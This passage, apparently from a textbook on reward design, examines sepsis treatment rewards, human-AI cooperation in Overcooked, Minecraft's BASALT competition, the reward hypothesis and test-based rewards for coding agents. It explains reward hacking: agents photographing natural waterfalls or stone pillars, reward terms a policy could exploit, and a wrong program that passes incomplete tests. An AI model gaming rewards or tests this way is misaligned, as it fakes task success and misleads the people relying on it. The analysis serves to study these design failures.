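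The scoring also slightly favoured rewards. A reward counted as correct even if other behaviour would have earned just as much, which was the case for 9 of the 47 per cent in the first row, whereas an incomplete goal counted as wrong.

Most participants still preferred goals. Specifying a goal took them 82 seconds on average, compared with 149 for a reward, and they found it less demanding.

The study shows that untrained people can write a usable reward for a small task when someone shows them exactly what the agent should do. The tasks were deterministic, so participants never had to decide how much weight to give a crash relative to a completed trip. The goal format does not include that weight, so a car following a goal in real traffic would have to get it from somewhere else.

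## Rewards in medicine and in work with human partners

Knox and his colleagues could check driving rewards against human judgement because nearly everyone prefers a parked car to a crashed one. Doctors and patients agree on fewer such comparisons. Some families would count a month on a ventilator as a success, but others would not. The people who live with the result seldom have a say in the reward.

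### Rewards for treating sepsis

Sepsis is a recurring benchmark for reinforcement learning in intensive care, according to Zhao's (2026) survey, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*. In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give fluids through a vein and, if blood pressure stays too low, add drugs called *vasopressors* to raise it. More than 40 per cent of patients with septic shock, the severe form, die in hospital. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that doctors still debate how to balance fluids against vasopressors, so a program has no agreed standard to copy.

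The best-known program is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It learned offline, from hospital records, to choose among 25 combinations of doses. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes the program's reward as +100 if the patient survives and −100 if not, with a discount factor of 0.99. Survival means being alive 90 days after admission to intensive care.

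This reward scores a patient who goes home healthy after a week the same as one who leaves hospital dependent on dialysis. It also ignores how much treatment the patient endured. "Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare" points out that such a simple reward is harder to get wrong. But it gives the learner only one signal per patient, which slows learning and makes estimates of a policy's value less reliable.

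*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) adds rewards during treatment, based on two measurements. The SOFA score adds up points for the failure of different organs, and lactate builds up in the blood when tissue gets too little oxygen. With the weights that *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) takes from this line of work, the reward for a step is

$$r = -0.025\,[\text{SOFA unchanged and above } 0] - 0.125\,\Delta\text{SOFA} - 2\tanh(\Delta\text{lactate})$$

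where $\Delta$ is the change since the previous step. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same measurements with weights that its researchers chose after trying several.

| | AI Clinician | 2017 reward | 2022 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient survives or dies | ±100 | ±15 | ±25 |
| What counts as survival | Alive after 90 days | Survives intensive care | Survives intensive care |
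| SOFA rises by one point (the change alone) | 0 | −0.125 | −1 |
| SOFA stays at 10 for one step | 0 | −0.025 | −1 |
| Lactate rises by one unit | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

A one-unit rise in lactate lowers the 2017 reward as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA score does, but it lowers the 2022 reward only as much as a 1.5-point rise. A patient who leaves intensive care and dies a week later counts as a success under both rewards but as a failure under the AI Clinician's.

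The lactate term also has a flaw. Its designers used the tanh function to limit the effect of unusually large changes. Suppose a patient's lactate jumps by 4 units in one step and then falls by 1 unit in each of the next four. The term subtracts 2.0 for the jump and adds 1.52 for each fall, for a total of about +4.1, although lactate is back at its starting level. A patient whose lactate never moved gets 0 from this term, but should score higher than the first patient. This doesn't show that any trained policy exploits the flaw, and survival still counts for much more.

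SOFA itself is a questionable reward for an agent that chooses doses. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the circulation part of the score depends on the vasopressor dose. Under the standard scoring rules, a patient with low blood pressure and no vasopressor gets 1 point for circulation. The same patient on more than a small dose of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, gets 4, even if the drug has brought the pressure back to normal. With the 2022 weights, starting the drug would immediately incur a penalty of 3. A high dose chosen by doctors is a reasonable sign that the patient is very ill, but the same rule discourages treatment when the agent chooses the dose.

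### How the reward changes the treatment

Some of the AI Clinician's developers later changed its reward. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four kinds of hazardous decision, such as giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure. They subtracted 30 points for each such decision and retrained the program, which then recommended low doses of vasopressors more often. Across 984,269 decision points, doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions, the original program recommended 20,079, and the retrained program recommended 18,929.

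The researchers chose the 30-point penalty by trial and error because it was enough to change the policy. If survival and death are 200 points apart, the program should accept a hazardous decision whenever it raises the chance of survival by more than 15 percentage points. A doctor might or might not accept that trade, but the researchers did not choose the number on that basis. Zhao argues against expressing absolute medical prohibitions only as large penalties, because an optimiser can violate a prohibition when the expected gain outweighs the penalty.

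Doctors' decisions also often conflicted with the definition of a hazard. When blood pressure was very low, they took the course of action defined as hazardous 54 per cent of the time. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. If so, the penalty discourages some sensible decisions.

Researchers can't easily tell which reward leads to better treatment, because they usually can't try the policies on patients. Instead, they use old records to estimate what would have happened, which is called *off-policy evaluation*. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) used this method to compare policies trained with different rewards. Estimated mortality ranged from 11.3 to 17.2 per cent, compared with 14.5 per cent for the doctors. The reward that led to the highest estimated mortality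 also led to the lowest when it was combined with another reward.

Such estimates deserve suspicion. On a scale from −100 to 100, Festor and colleagues put the value of the original AI Clinician at 99.5 and that of the doctors at 0. This would mean that almost every patient survives under the program and half die under the doctors, and neither is plausible. *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments, in which results varied with the evaluation method and with how researchers had set up the problem. With some combinations of reward and evaluation method, choosing treatments at random beat reinforcement learning.

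OVISS, a prominent 2025 study, examined when to give patients in septic shock a second vasopressor, vasopressin, in addition to norepinephrine. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that the learned policy starts vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose is about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 in practice. The study projected that following the policy would lower the odds of death by 19 per cent.

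Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, examined OVISS from a clinician's point of view. The OVISS reward includes −20 for death and +1 when the norepinephrine dose goes down. They note that the small rewards can add up to more than the penalty for death. Without discounting, 20 reductions cancel it. They suggest repeating the analysis with a reward in which this can't happen.

Another problem is that the reward directly credits the best-established effect of vasopressin. According to their summary of the clinical trials, drugs of this kind reduced the need for norepinephrine and similar drugs, but the evidence that they saved lives was weak. A policy could therefore earn more reward by starting vasopressin early even if doing so saved nobody. The timing in OVISS may still be right, and its results held up in several sets of records, but a trial with patients would be better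 evidence than another estimate.

### Asking clinicians

One response is to let clinicians set the reward. *medDreamer* (2025) uses a SOFA and lactate reward much like the 2017 one, with weights it attributes to clinicians. In *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), clinicians review surprising recommendations so that researchers can revise the problem. This is trial-and-error design with better-qualified reviewers, though they still see only the cases somebody selects.

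In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) instead used the discharge summaries that doctors had already written for intensive-care patients. They used a language model to rate each patient's course from 1 to 5 based on the summary, then trained a reward function to give higher returns to the better-rated courses. Three clinicians also rated 150 of the summaries, and their ratings agreed with the model's about as well as with each other's.

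The table shows how closely the total reward for a patient's stay tracked three other measures, with 0 meaning no relation. NEWS2 is a warning score based on vital signs.

| Reward | Days without organ support | Vasopressor dose | Fluid dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | 0.38 | −0.15 | −0.02 |
| SOFA and lactate | 0.30 | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| NEWS2 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −0.07 |
| Discharge summaries | 0.48 | −0.30 | −0.18 |

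Tan and colleagues trained the same algorithm with each of these rewards. To compare the policies, they checked whether patients did worse when their doctors' doses were further from the doses each policy recommended. The results for deaths were about the same for the policies trained on summaries, on survival, and on SOFA and lactate. The policy trained on summaries was more strongly associated with quick recovery and light treatment.

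That comparison favours policies that recommend little treatment. Very ill patients receive high doses, far from what such a policy would recommend, and they also do worse. The researchers adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, but not for any later deterioration. They present the results as associations and don't claim that the policy would improve outcomes.

The rating scale also contains a judgement that patients might reject. It gives 1 to a death after rapid or potentially preventable decline and 2 to a death after a long, largely irreversible illness. That makes sense for judging care, since the second death was harder to prevent, but someone choosing between the two for themselves might well prefer the quick death. The clinicians who checked the ratings used the same scale, so their agreement doesn't establish that the scale is right.

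### Partners in a kitchen

In the video game Overcooked, the players work for the same reward. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes a simplified version built for research. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both players 20 points.

The usual way to train an agent for such a game is *self-play*, in which its partner is a copy of itself. The copies develop habits that work because both share them. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top pot. When a person filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents relied on everyone walking round in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

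Self-play has worked well in competitive games, where an opponent's unexpected mistake usually helps the agent, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts both players. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that chooses an option worth 8 if its partner responds perfectly, but the partner doesn't and both get 1.

The study compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained with a small population of other agents, and agents trained mainly with a model that imitated recorded human play. Sixty people recruited online each played with one kind of agent in five kitchens, for 400 steps per game. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage over each was statistically significant.

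Before this analysis, the researchers removed 41 games. Some were incomplete, but in many the person had mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see how it would react. With these games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Removing them was reasonable for a study of cooperation, but it means the main result covers only people who accepted the goal they were given.

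Later experiments also give players their goal. The instructions in *CooT* (2025) tell participants to serve as many orders as they can, and the score stays on the screen. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) infers that players have a "mutual goal" because they all get the same reward. A cook in a real kitchen might care more about a quiet shift than about making one more soup.

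### A poor partner model or an incomplete reward

The soup reward already favours the behaviour people wanted, because an agent that adapts to its partner delivers more soup. The self-play agents' failures don't show that the reward was wrong, since changing the training partner improved the results with the same reward.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a harder case, in a version of the game that also has tomatoes. The agent had trained with varied partners, but all of them had learned to maximise the game's reward, which in this kitchen meant making onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the agent adds onions anyway, and the mixed soup is worth nothing.

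The agent loses points when it spoils the soup, so this is a mistake even by the game's reward, and a better model of the partner would prevent it. But an agent that understood the person perfectly could still insist on onion soup because it earned more. A better partner model wouldn't fix this second fault, because the reward doesn't include the person's dislike of onions. The paper's remedy is to train the agent with partners who have many different preferences, including some that lower the score. Its title calls such people "biased", which is true only if the score defines the goal.

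| What the agent does | Does it lower the score? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Waits at one pot while the partner fills the other | Yes | Poor partner model |
| Spoils the partner's tomato soup | Yes | Poor partner model |
| Insists on onion soup because it earns more | No | Preference missing from the reward |
| Relies on the partner to keep stepping aside | Hardly, once the partner has learned to | Partner's effort missing from the reward |

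The last row matters because people do adapt to the agent. Carroll and colleagues saw players learn to keep out of a stubborn agent's way. They think this made self-play agents look better with people than they had in simulation. Such adaptation raises the score whether or not the person enjoys it.

Researchers can ask people directly what an agent is like as a partner. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents in the ring-shaped kitchen and rated them on a seven-point survey scale. One agent achieved a higher average score than an expert human partner did. Such ratings can reveal frustration that the number of soups can't, but they are separate from the reward, so an agent trained only on soups doesn't learn from them.

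### Who decides when people disagree

Better data about people's wishes wouldn't by itself produce one reward. Suppose that of 100 patients on treatment A, 50 recover well, 30 survive with a severe disability and 20 die. On treatment B, 60 recover well, 10 survive with a severe disability and 30 die. (These numbers are invented.) Let a good recovery be worth 1, death 0 and survival with the disability $d$. The totals are

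$$A = 50 + 30d \qquad B = 60 + 10d$$

Under a survival-only reward, $d$ is 1 and treatment A scores higher. Someone who puts $d$ at 0.8 also prefers A, by 74 to 68, while someone who puts it at 0.2 prefers B, by 62 to 56. Averaging their two values of $d$ gives 0.5, at which the treatments tie, so the average doesn't help either person choose.

For a decision that affects only one patient, the program could use that patient's own value. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, a simulation study from 2026, reviews methods that statisticians have developed for doing this. Its own method also represents cases where patients and healthcare providers disagree. But patients in septic shock often can't answer questions, so a relative or doctor may have to guess the patient's value.

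Individual values are not enough when patients compete for beds or staff. Zhao notes that giving one person an appointment or a monitor can delay care for another, and that different ideas of equality lead to different policies. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, say that specifying a reward often amounts to a public policy decision. In practice, the person who writes the code frequently makes that decision by default, as the audited driving papers illustrate.

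### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed a standard document to accompany a system and make such choices visible. A Reward Report has six sections: basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the people and institutions involved, the implementation, the evaluation and the plans for maintenance. Designers use it to explain where the measures in the reward came from, how they set the relative weights, which other measures they monitor, and whether people can contest the system's decisions. They must also say what would cause them to revise the report, and log changes after deployment.

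A report on the AI Clinician would have to record that the first reward counted only survival and that the developers later added a 30-point penalty, a number they found by trial and error. A hospital could then ask whether its own doctors agree with the four definitions of a hazard. Without a report, someone has to piece this together from several papers.

Gilbert and colleagues published example reports on Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, the film-recommendation project MovieLens and the traffic project Flow. They worked with BlenderBot 3's designers on the first of these. The examples show that outsiders can fill in the template, sometimes with the developers' help, but not that any organisation has adopted the reports as a routine and kept them up to date.

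The proposal depends on that routine, because many effects appear only after people start using a system. In their white paper, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators and standards bodies use the reports, that outside auditors check them, and that courts hear challenges to the choices they record.

Even a complete report can't list a consequence that nobody has noticed. The designer who left lava at 0 would have documented the values for path and grass but not lava. A later entry could record the accident, but that would only help later users. Writing down a value for $d$ also doesn't make it acceptable to patients who disagree with it. They need a way to change the value or refuse the treatment, and a report can be accurate even if all it records is that they have neither.

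## Open-ended tasks that have no agreed reward function

Some tasks have no initial reward function for people to criticize and revise, whereas a doctor who rejects the AI Clinician's reward can name the number she would change. One example is building a beautiful waterfall in the video game Minecraft, which researchers set as a task in the 2021 BASALT competition (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks).

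### Why Minecraft

*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) tests whether agents can learn a goal from people. It uses Minecraft, where players explore a large world of blocks they can dig up, carry and stack, because people pursue so many different goals in the game. The usual benchmarks are less suitable because agents can make progress without learning the goal from people. An Atari agent can score well by seeking novelty, and a Hopper agent can earn a third of the expert's return just by staying upright. In Minecraft, one player may build a castle while another breeds pigs, and the game continues for both. Staying alive and exploring doesn't bring an agent closer to a specific goal, such as putting two pigs in a pen.

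The competition had four tasks. The time limits are for the second round in 2022 and come from *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023).

| Task | What the agent should do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Find a natural cave without digging down to one | 3 minutes |
| MakeWaterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes |
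| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Build a pen with a gate next to a village house and put two animals of one kind in it, without harming the village | 5 minutes |
| BuildVillageHouse | Build a house in the style of the village, without harming the village, and show it from all sides | 12 minutes |

The environments give no reward. Teams could use nearly any method, including a reward or script they wrote themselves, but they could not extract extra information from the simulator, such as whether the agent was in a village. The organisers prohibited this because the real world offers no similar access.

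To score the agents, people watched two videos of different agents attempting the same task in the same world and picked the better one. TrueSkill, a rating system for competitive games, turned these choices into a score for each agent. It keeps an estimate of each agent's skill and of how uncertain that estimate is, and it revises uncertain estimates more. The organisers then rescaled the scores on each task:

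$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score on the task and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose three agents fail in much the same way and score 24.9, 25.0 and 25.1. Dividing by $\sigma$ would put the third agent 1 point above average, whereas dividing by 1 would put it 0.1 above. An agent's final result is its average over the four tasks. This result depends on which other agents took part, so scores from different years are not comparable.

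### Writing a reward for the waterfall

The agent starts in the mountains with a bucket of water and some tools. In the 2022 version, it takes its picture by pressing Escape, which also ends the episode, so the last frame is the picture. Suppose a programmer tries to write a reward for this task using only the images on the screen.

An obvious reward for making a waterfall is +1 if a trained image classifier detects falling water in the last frame. An agent can earn this without making a waterfall. Mountains in Minecraft have natural waterfalls, so the agent can walk up to one and press Escape to end the episode. The organisers' baseline, a network trained to copy human players, also went to waterfalls but rarely made one, presumably because pouring water is a tiny fraction of what people do in the recordings.

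The programmer therefore also requires the agent to have emptied its bucket, which is visible on the screen. The agent can still satisfy the reward function by pouring the water onto flat ground and walking to a natural waterfall. The reward function also needs memory, because the last frame doesn't show what happened to the bucket two minutes earlier.

Next, the program tracks where the agent has walked and gives the reward only if the falling water is where the agent poured it. This is harder to code but probably possible. The agent can still pour its water over a one-block step and stand so close that blue fills the screen.

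Suppose the programmer requires a waterfall to drop at least ten blocks and water to cover between a fifth and a half of the picture. An agent can meet these requirements by stacking its stone into a bare pillar, pouring water off the top and photographing the result against a wall of dirt. A small waterfall in a pretty valley would fail, though it may be exactly what the person who set the task wanted.

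That leaves "beautiful" and "scenic". The programmer could reward trees, a distant horizon and the colours of a sunset, but these are guesses about taste, and an agent could earn the reward by photographing the sunset with a sliver of water at the edge. Training a network on pictures that people have rated would probably work better. The reward would then come from the raters instead of the programmer.

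With access to the simulator, a program could easily determine where the water came from by following it from the bucket. The ban on simulator data therefore accounts for some of the difficulty, and more effort would overcome some of the rest, but neither simulator access nor more effort would help much with the pillar.

*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the judges' form for 2022, which has a similar division. Judges first answered whether each player had created a waterfall and whether the video ended with the player looking at it. A program could answer both questions, at least in principle. Judges then compared the two players' efficiency, choice of location, picture and resemblance to a human player. Finally, they decided who was better overall, and each judge could decide how to weigh a good location against a slow climb.

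### How the agents did

Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that ten teams entered agents for all four tasks. The winning team, KAIROS, had labelled about 82,000 images to train a classifier to recognise features such as caves, water and mountains. Its agent learned navigation from human demonstrations, but hand-written rules carried out most other subtasks and determined when to switch from one subtask to another. Judges found this agent the most human-like. The top three teams scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, close enough that a second round of judging might have changed their order.

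In 2022, teams could start from VPT, a network that OpenAI had already trained to play Minecraft. The team GoUp won by combining VPT and image recognition with scripts. To build a house, for instance, its program ran fixed sequences of actions for pillars, walls and doors. For comparison, two of the organisers recorded themselves doing the tasks, and the table gives the better of the two.

| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
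|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| GoUp (first) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Copying baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

The *BEDD* dataset contains all 3,049 comparisons behind these scores and 13,928 videos of people doing the tasks. The detailed answers for the waterfall task show that GoUp came closer to the human players in how often it made a waterfall, but did much worse than they did on location and on the picture.

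By October 2026, agents could do some of these tasks without scripts. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Mirror, which has two parts. A video model, trained on nearly 3,000 hours of people playing Minecraft and then on demonstrations of the task, predicts what a competent player would see next. A second network learns by practice which keys and mouse movements produce that view. Mirror needs no reward, and its basic version needs no record of which keys the human players pressed. The table gives success rates after about five hours of practice in the game.

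| Task | Mirror | Mirror, with recorded key presses | Best other learned agent | GoUp's scripts | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 82% | 91% | 64% | 36% | 95% |
| Waterfall | 36% | 45% | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| Pen | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| House | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

The agents' percentages are all consistent with 11 attempts per task, which is also the number of test worlds in the benchmark. If each agent made 11 attempts, the difference between 36 and 45 per cent is one successful waterfall. A success rate also counts every success equally, so it can miss differences in quality. In the 2022 house-building results, GoUp succeeds almost as often as people do, yet judges who compared the houses rated it more than a point below the human experts.

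Other researchers avoid the problem by choosing structures that a program can grade. In *MineCEraft* (2026), language models build in Minecraft by writing code instead of using a keyboard and mouse, and fixed rules score the result. The instructions state the engineering assumptions, so less depends on shared understanding. Grading by rule is also much cheaper than collecting human comparisons, which cost nearly $15,000 for *BEDD*.

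### Are the tasks too simple?

The organisers expected teams to need to learn from human feedback to do well. Since programs with a large hand-written part won both competitions, one can object that the tasks are weak evidence of how hard goals are to specify. A script such as "climb, pour, step back, turn round" works reasonably well for making a waterfall, and a team that knows the task months in advance has time to perfect it. A stricter test would announce the task only after training, or require one agent to follow any instruction a player types.

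There are two good replies. First, people who build real systems also know the task in advance, so banning recipes would have made the competition less realistic. Second, a recipe differs from a reward function because it tells the agent what to do without defining what counts as a good result. GoUp's success therefore shows that making a waterfall is easy to script, but "beautiful" could still be hard to define. The recipes also took a lot of effort, as GoUp's team labelled nearly 26,000 images to make theirs work.

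The objection is stronger for the animal pen. Most of its requirements can be counted, such as two animals of one kind, none of another, and at least one gate. A program with access to the simulator could check nearly all of them, yet learned agents still failed every time. The agents evidently have trouble building the pen, whether or not it is hard to specify. BASALT is therefore decent evidence that a few words in a task description can be hard to turn into code, but weak evidence about how often this matters elsewhere.

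The competition also had a specification problem, because the organisers in 2022 wanted research on human feedback but the ranking measured only how good the videos looked. They had foreseen this and added prizes for interesting research. One went to KAIROS, which had by then switched to learning from human comparisons and finished slightly below the baseline.

### Learning from people instead

Learning from human feedback is the main alternative to writing a reward by hand. People can demonstrate the task, correct the agent or compare pieces of its behaviour. To learn from comparisons, a program usually assumes that people choose between two clips like this:

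$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\beta R_1}}{e^{\beta R_1} + e^{\beta R_2}}$$

$R_1$ and $R_2$ are the returns of the clips under the reward being learned, and $\beta$ measures how reliable the rater is. If $\beta$ is 1 and the first clip's return is two points higher, the rater picks it 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the reward to make these probabilities match the rater's answers. This method suits open-ended tasks because a rater can recognise a beautiful waterfall without defining one.

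BASALT's results for this approach are mixed. None of the top teams in 2021 asked people for feedback during training. The third-placed team, NotYourRL, trained a reward model on comparisons, but it lacked the time to collect human judgements and labelled the clips automatically. It always ranked clips of humans above clips of the agent, and later clips above earlier ones. The model predicted the preferred clip more than 80 per cent of the time on all four tasks, but training on it brought no visible improvement, so the team left it out. The model may have learned only to distinguish human play from the agent's, not to judge how well the task was done. In 2022, KAIROS and a team called KABasalt used real human comparisons, and both performed about as well as the copying baseline. They were allowed ten hours of human feedback and four days on one graphics card, so their results are only weak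 evidence against the method. Mirror's success on caves and waterfalls is evidence in its favour, since demonstrations are also a form of feedback.

Better algorithms won't remove the problems that come from the raters. The formula treats a rater's mistakes as random, and collecting more answers averages out random mistakes but doesn't correct for things that every rater overlooks. The videos show only what the player is facing, so an agent could trample crops while walking backwards without losing votes. The comparisons would then contain as little information about crops as the designer's training maps did about lava.

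Some raters also paid little attention, although all of them had passed a quiz on Minecraft. The organisers of the 2022 competition discarded 417 answers, about 12 per cent of the total, for faults such as duplicated or irrelevant explanations. They had allowed 15 minutes for each comparison, and raters took about five on average.

Judges called a draw in 28 to 44 per cent of the 2022 comparisons, depending on the task. In 2021, with different judges and weaker agents, 80 per cent were draws. A public leaderboard that year ranked the teams in a completely different order from the final judging, but it had too few votes to be reliable.

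Raters also bring assumptions. The form showed them example videos and explained why these were good, so the organisers' taste probably influenced the answers. Shah and colleagues did not think biased raters were a major problem for the competition, because teams were supposed to aim at whatever the raters would reward. They add that anyone building a real application would also have to check whether the raters' judgements match what is valuable. They also point out that when people disagree, feedback can only teach an agent to match some particular person.

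Demonstrations have similar gaps. The dataset counts a demonstration as a success if the player ended the episode manually instead of dying or running out of time, and 95 per cent meet this criterion. They include one by a player who hit Escape less than two seconds into the search for a cave, probably by accident, but exclude those of several players who built a waterfall and looked at it until time ran out.

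A measure that needs no raters would avoid the problems with human ratings. In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) tested three such measures on recordings of seven agents in Minecraft and three Atari games. Input entropy is roughly how varied the agent's observations are, information gain is how much it learns about how its world works, and empowerment is how much its actions influence what it sees next. All three correlated more strongly with similarity to human behaviour than with task reward. Input entropy and information gain also correlated more strongly with that similarity than task reward did, so someone who wants an agent to play like a person might do better to measure information gain than task reward.

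This correlation was found in recorded behaviour, and it might not hold once an agent is trained to maximise the measure. Average speed also looked like a good proxy for traffic flow until agents with larger networks parked a car on the ramp. An agent could also play like a person without doing the task. For example, a player who explores the mountains all day with a full bucket gains plenty of information but doesn't build a waterfall.

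### Effort or format

Perhaps the programmer gave up on the waterfall too early, or perhaps some goals can't be expressed as a number for each step that the agent adds up. According to the reward hypothesis, every goal can be expressed this way. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tested this for *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current step and not on anything before it.

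In its simplest version, "On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" defines a task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if all acceptable policies earn the same return and every other policy earns less. One task that cannot be expressed this way is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is, when the state is only the agent's position.

A smaller case of the same kind shows why. A robot paints a door and then a window frame, each either red or blue, and the colours must match. Let $D$ and $W$ be the rewards for painting the door and the window frame. Whatever numbers the designer chooses,

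$$(D_{\text{red}} + W_{\text{red}}) + (D_{\text{blue}} + W_{\text{blue}}) = (D_{\text{red}} + W_{\text{blue}}) + (D_{\text{blue}} + W_{\text{red}})$$

The left side is the sum of the two matching results, and the right side is the sum of the two clashing ones. If both matching results earned more than both clashing ones, the left side would be larger, but it never is. Discounting only rescales the $W$ terms.

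Including the colour of the door in the robot's state solves this, because the reward can then be 1 for a matching frame. The waterfall reward needed the same fix when it depended on earlier information about the bucket. The format was therefore a small obstacle there.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward for a given task and finite environment, or reports that none exists. In nearly every setting they tried with small random environments, the method found no suitable reward for some of the tasks. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A designer may therefore have to know which environment the agent will work in before choosing a reward.

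*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* lists the conditions on a person's preferences under which a Markov reward always exists. The preferences are over outcomes, which can be gambles between several histories.

| Condition | Meaning | A goal that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two outcomes, the person prefers one or finds them equally good | Having no view on whether a tall waterfall or a scenic one is better |
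| Transitivity | Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Liking A over B for height, B over C for its setting and C over A for the light |
| Independence | If a coin flip may replace either A or B with the same C, the preference between A and B stays the same | The fastest taxi whose average crash risk stays under a limit |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any risk of flooding the village for a better picture |
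| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step | Matching the window frame to the door |

If the taxi's fast route is twice as risky as the limit allows, the slow route is better. But if a coin flip keeps the taxi safely in the garage half the time, the fast route's average risk falls to the limit, and the fast route becomes the better choice.

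The first four conditions guarantee that a utility $u$ exists for whole histories. One can then define the reward for a step as the change in utility it brings, but calculating that may require remembering everything that has happened. The fifth condition removes the need for memory, because the utility of a history that begins with step $t$ and continues with $h$ becomes

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

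The painted door violates the fifth condition because a red door makes a red frame better and a blue door makes it worse. Multiplying a preference by a number between 0 and 1 can shrink or erase it but can't reverse it.

Not all of these violations are mistakes. A person who refuses to risk the village, whatever the benefit, has an understandable goal, and so does a company with a limit on crashes. A reward function can't express these goals on its own, so a designer would have to state the limit separately.

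These results don't help the programmer define "beautiful". Abel and colleagues separate deciding what the task is from expressing it to an agent, and their theorems concern only the second step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* likewise starts from preferences that somebody already has. The judges' form had only one "draw" option, so those who chose it may have found two waterfalls equally good, which is compatible with completeness, or may have had no idea how to compare them, which violates it. The person who set the task may be just as unsure, and may discover that they dislike stone pillars only when an agent submits a picture of one.

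## Software tests as rewards for coding agents

Software looks easier to score than a beautiful waterfall, because another program can run it and check the results. A *coding agent* is a language model that can read and edit files and run commands. A benchmark task for a coding agent usually consists of a written request, a code base to change and a set of *tests*, which are short programs that call the new code and compare its output with what the test's author expected. The agent typically scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

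Developers often use the same result in training. CoderForge-Preview, an open collection for this purpose, contains 258,000 recorded attempts at programming tasks. According to *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026), the collection's makers counted an attempt as successful if the code passed all the tests.

### Two ways for a test to be wrong

Suppose the request is "Add a function that gives the average of a product's ratings." The test author has decided that a product without ratings should get 0, but the request doesn't mention this. One test checks that ratings of 4 and 5 give 4.5, and the other checks that an empty list gives 0.

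| Program | Ratings 4, 5 | No ratings | Score | Ratings 1, 5, 5, 5 (untested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author's | 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| True average, or "no ratings yet" | 4.5 | "no ratings yet" | 0 | 4 |
| Halfway between lowest and highest, or 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The program that answers "no ratings yet" fails, even though it is correct on a reasonable reading of the request. Many shops would prefer it, because an average of 0 would rank a new product below the worst one in the catalogue. The program that looks only at the lowest and highest ratings is wrong on any reading, but it passes because no test uses more than two ratings.

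The wrong program would fail an extra test with the ratings 1, 5, 5 and 5. But each new test can introduce another unstated choice. For example, a program that rounds to 4.3 would fail a test that requires 4.33 for the ratings 4, 4 and 5.

### SWE-bench Verified

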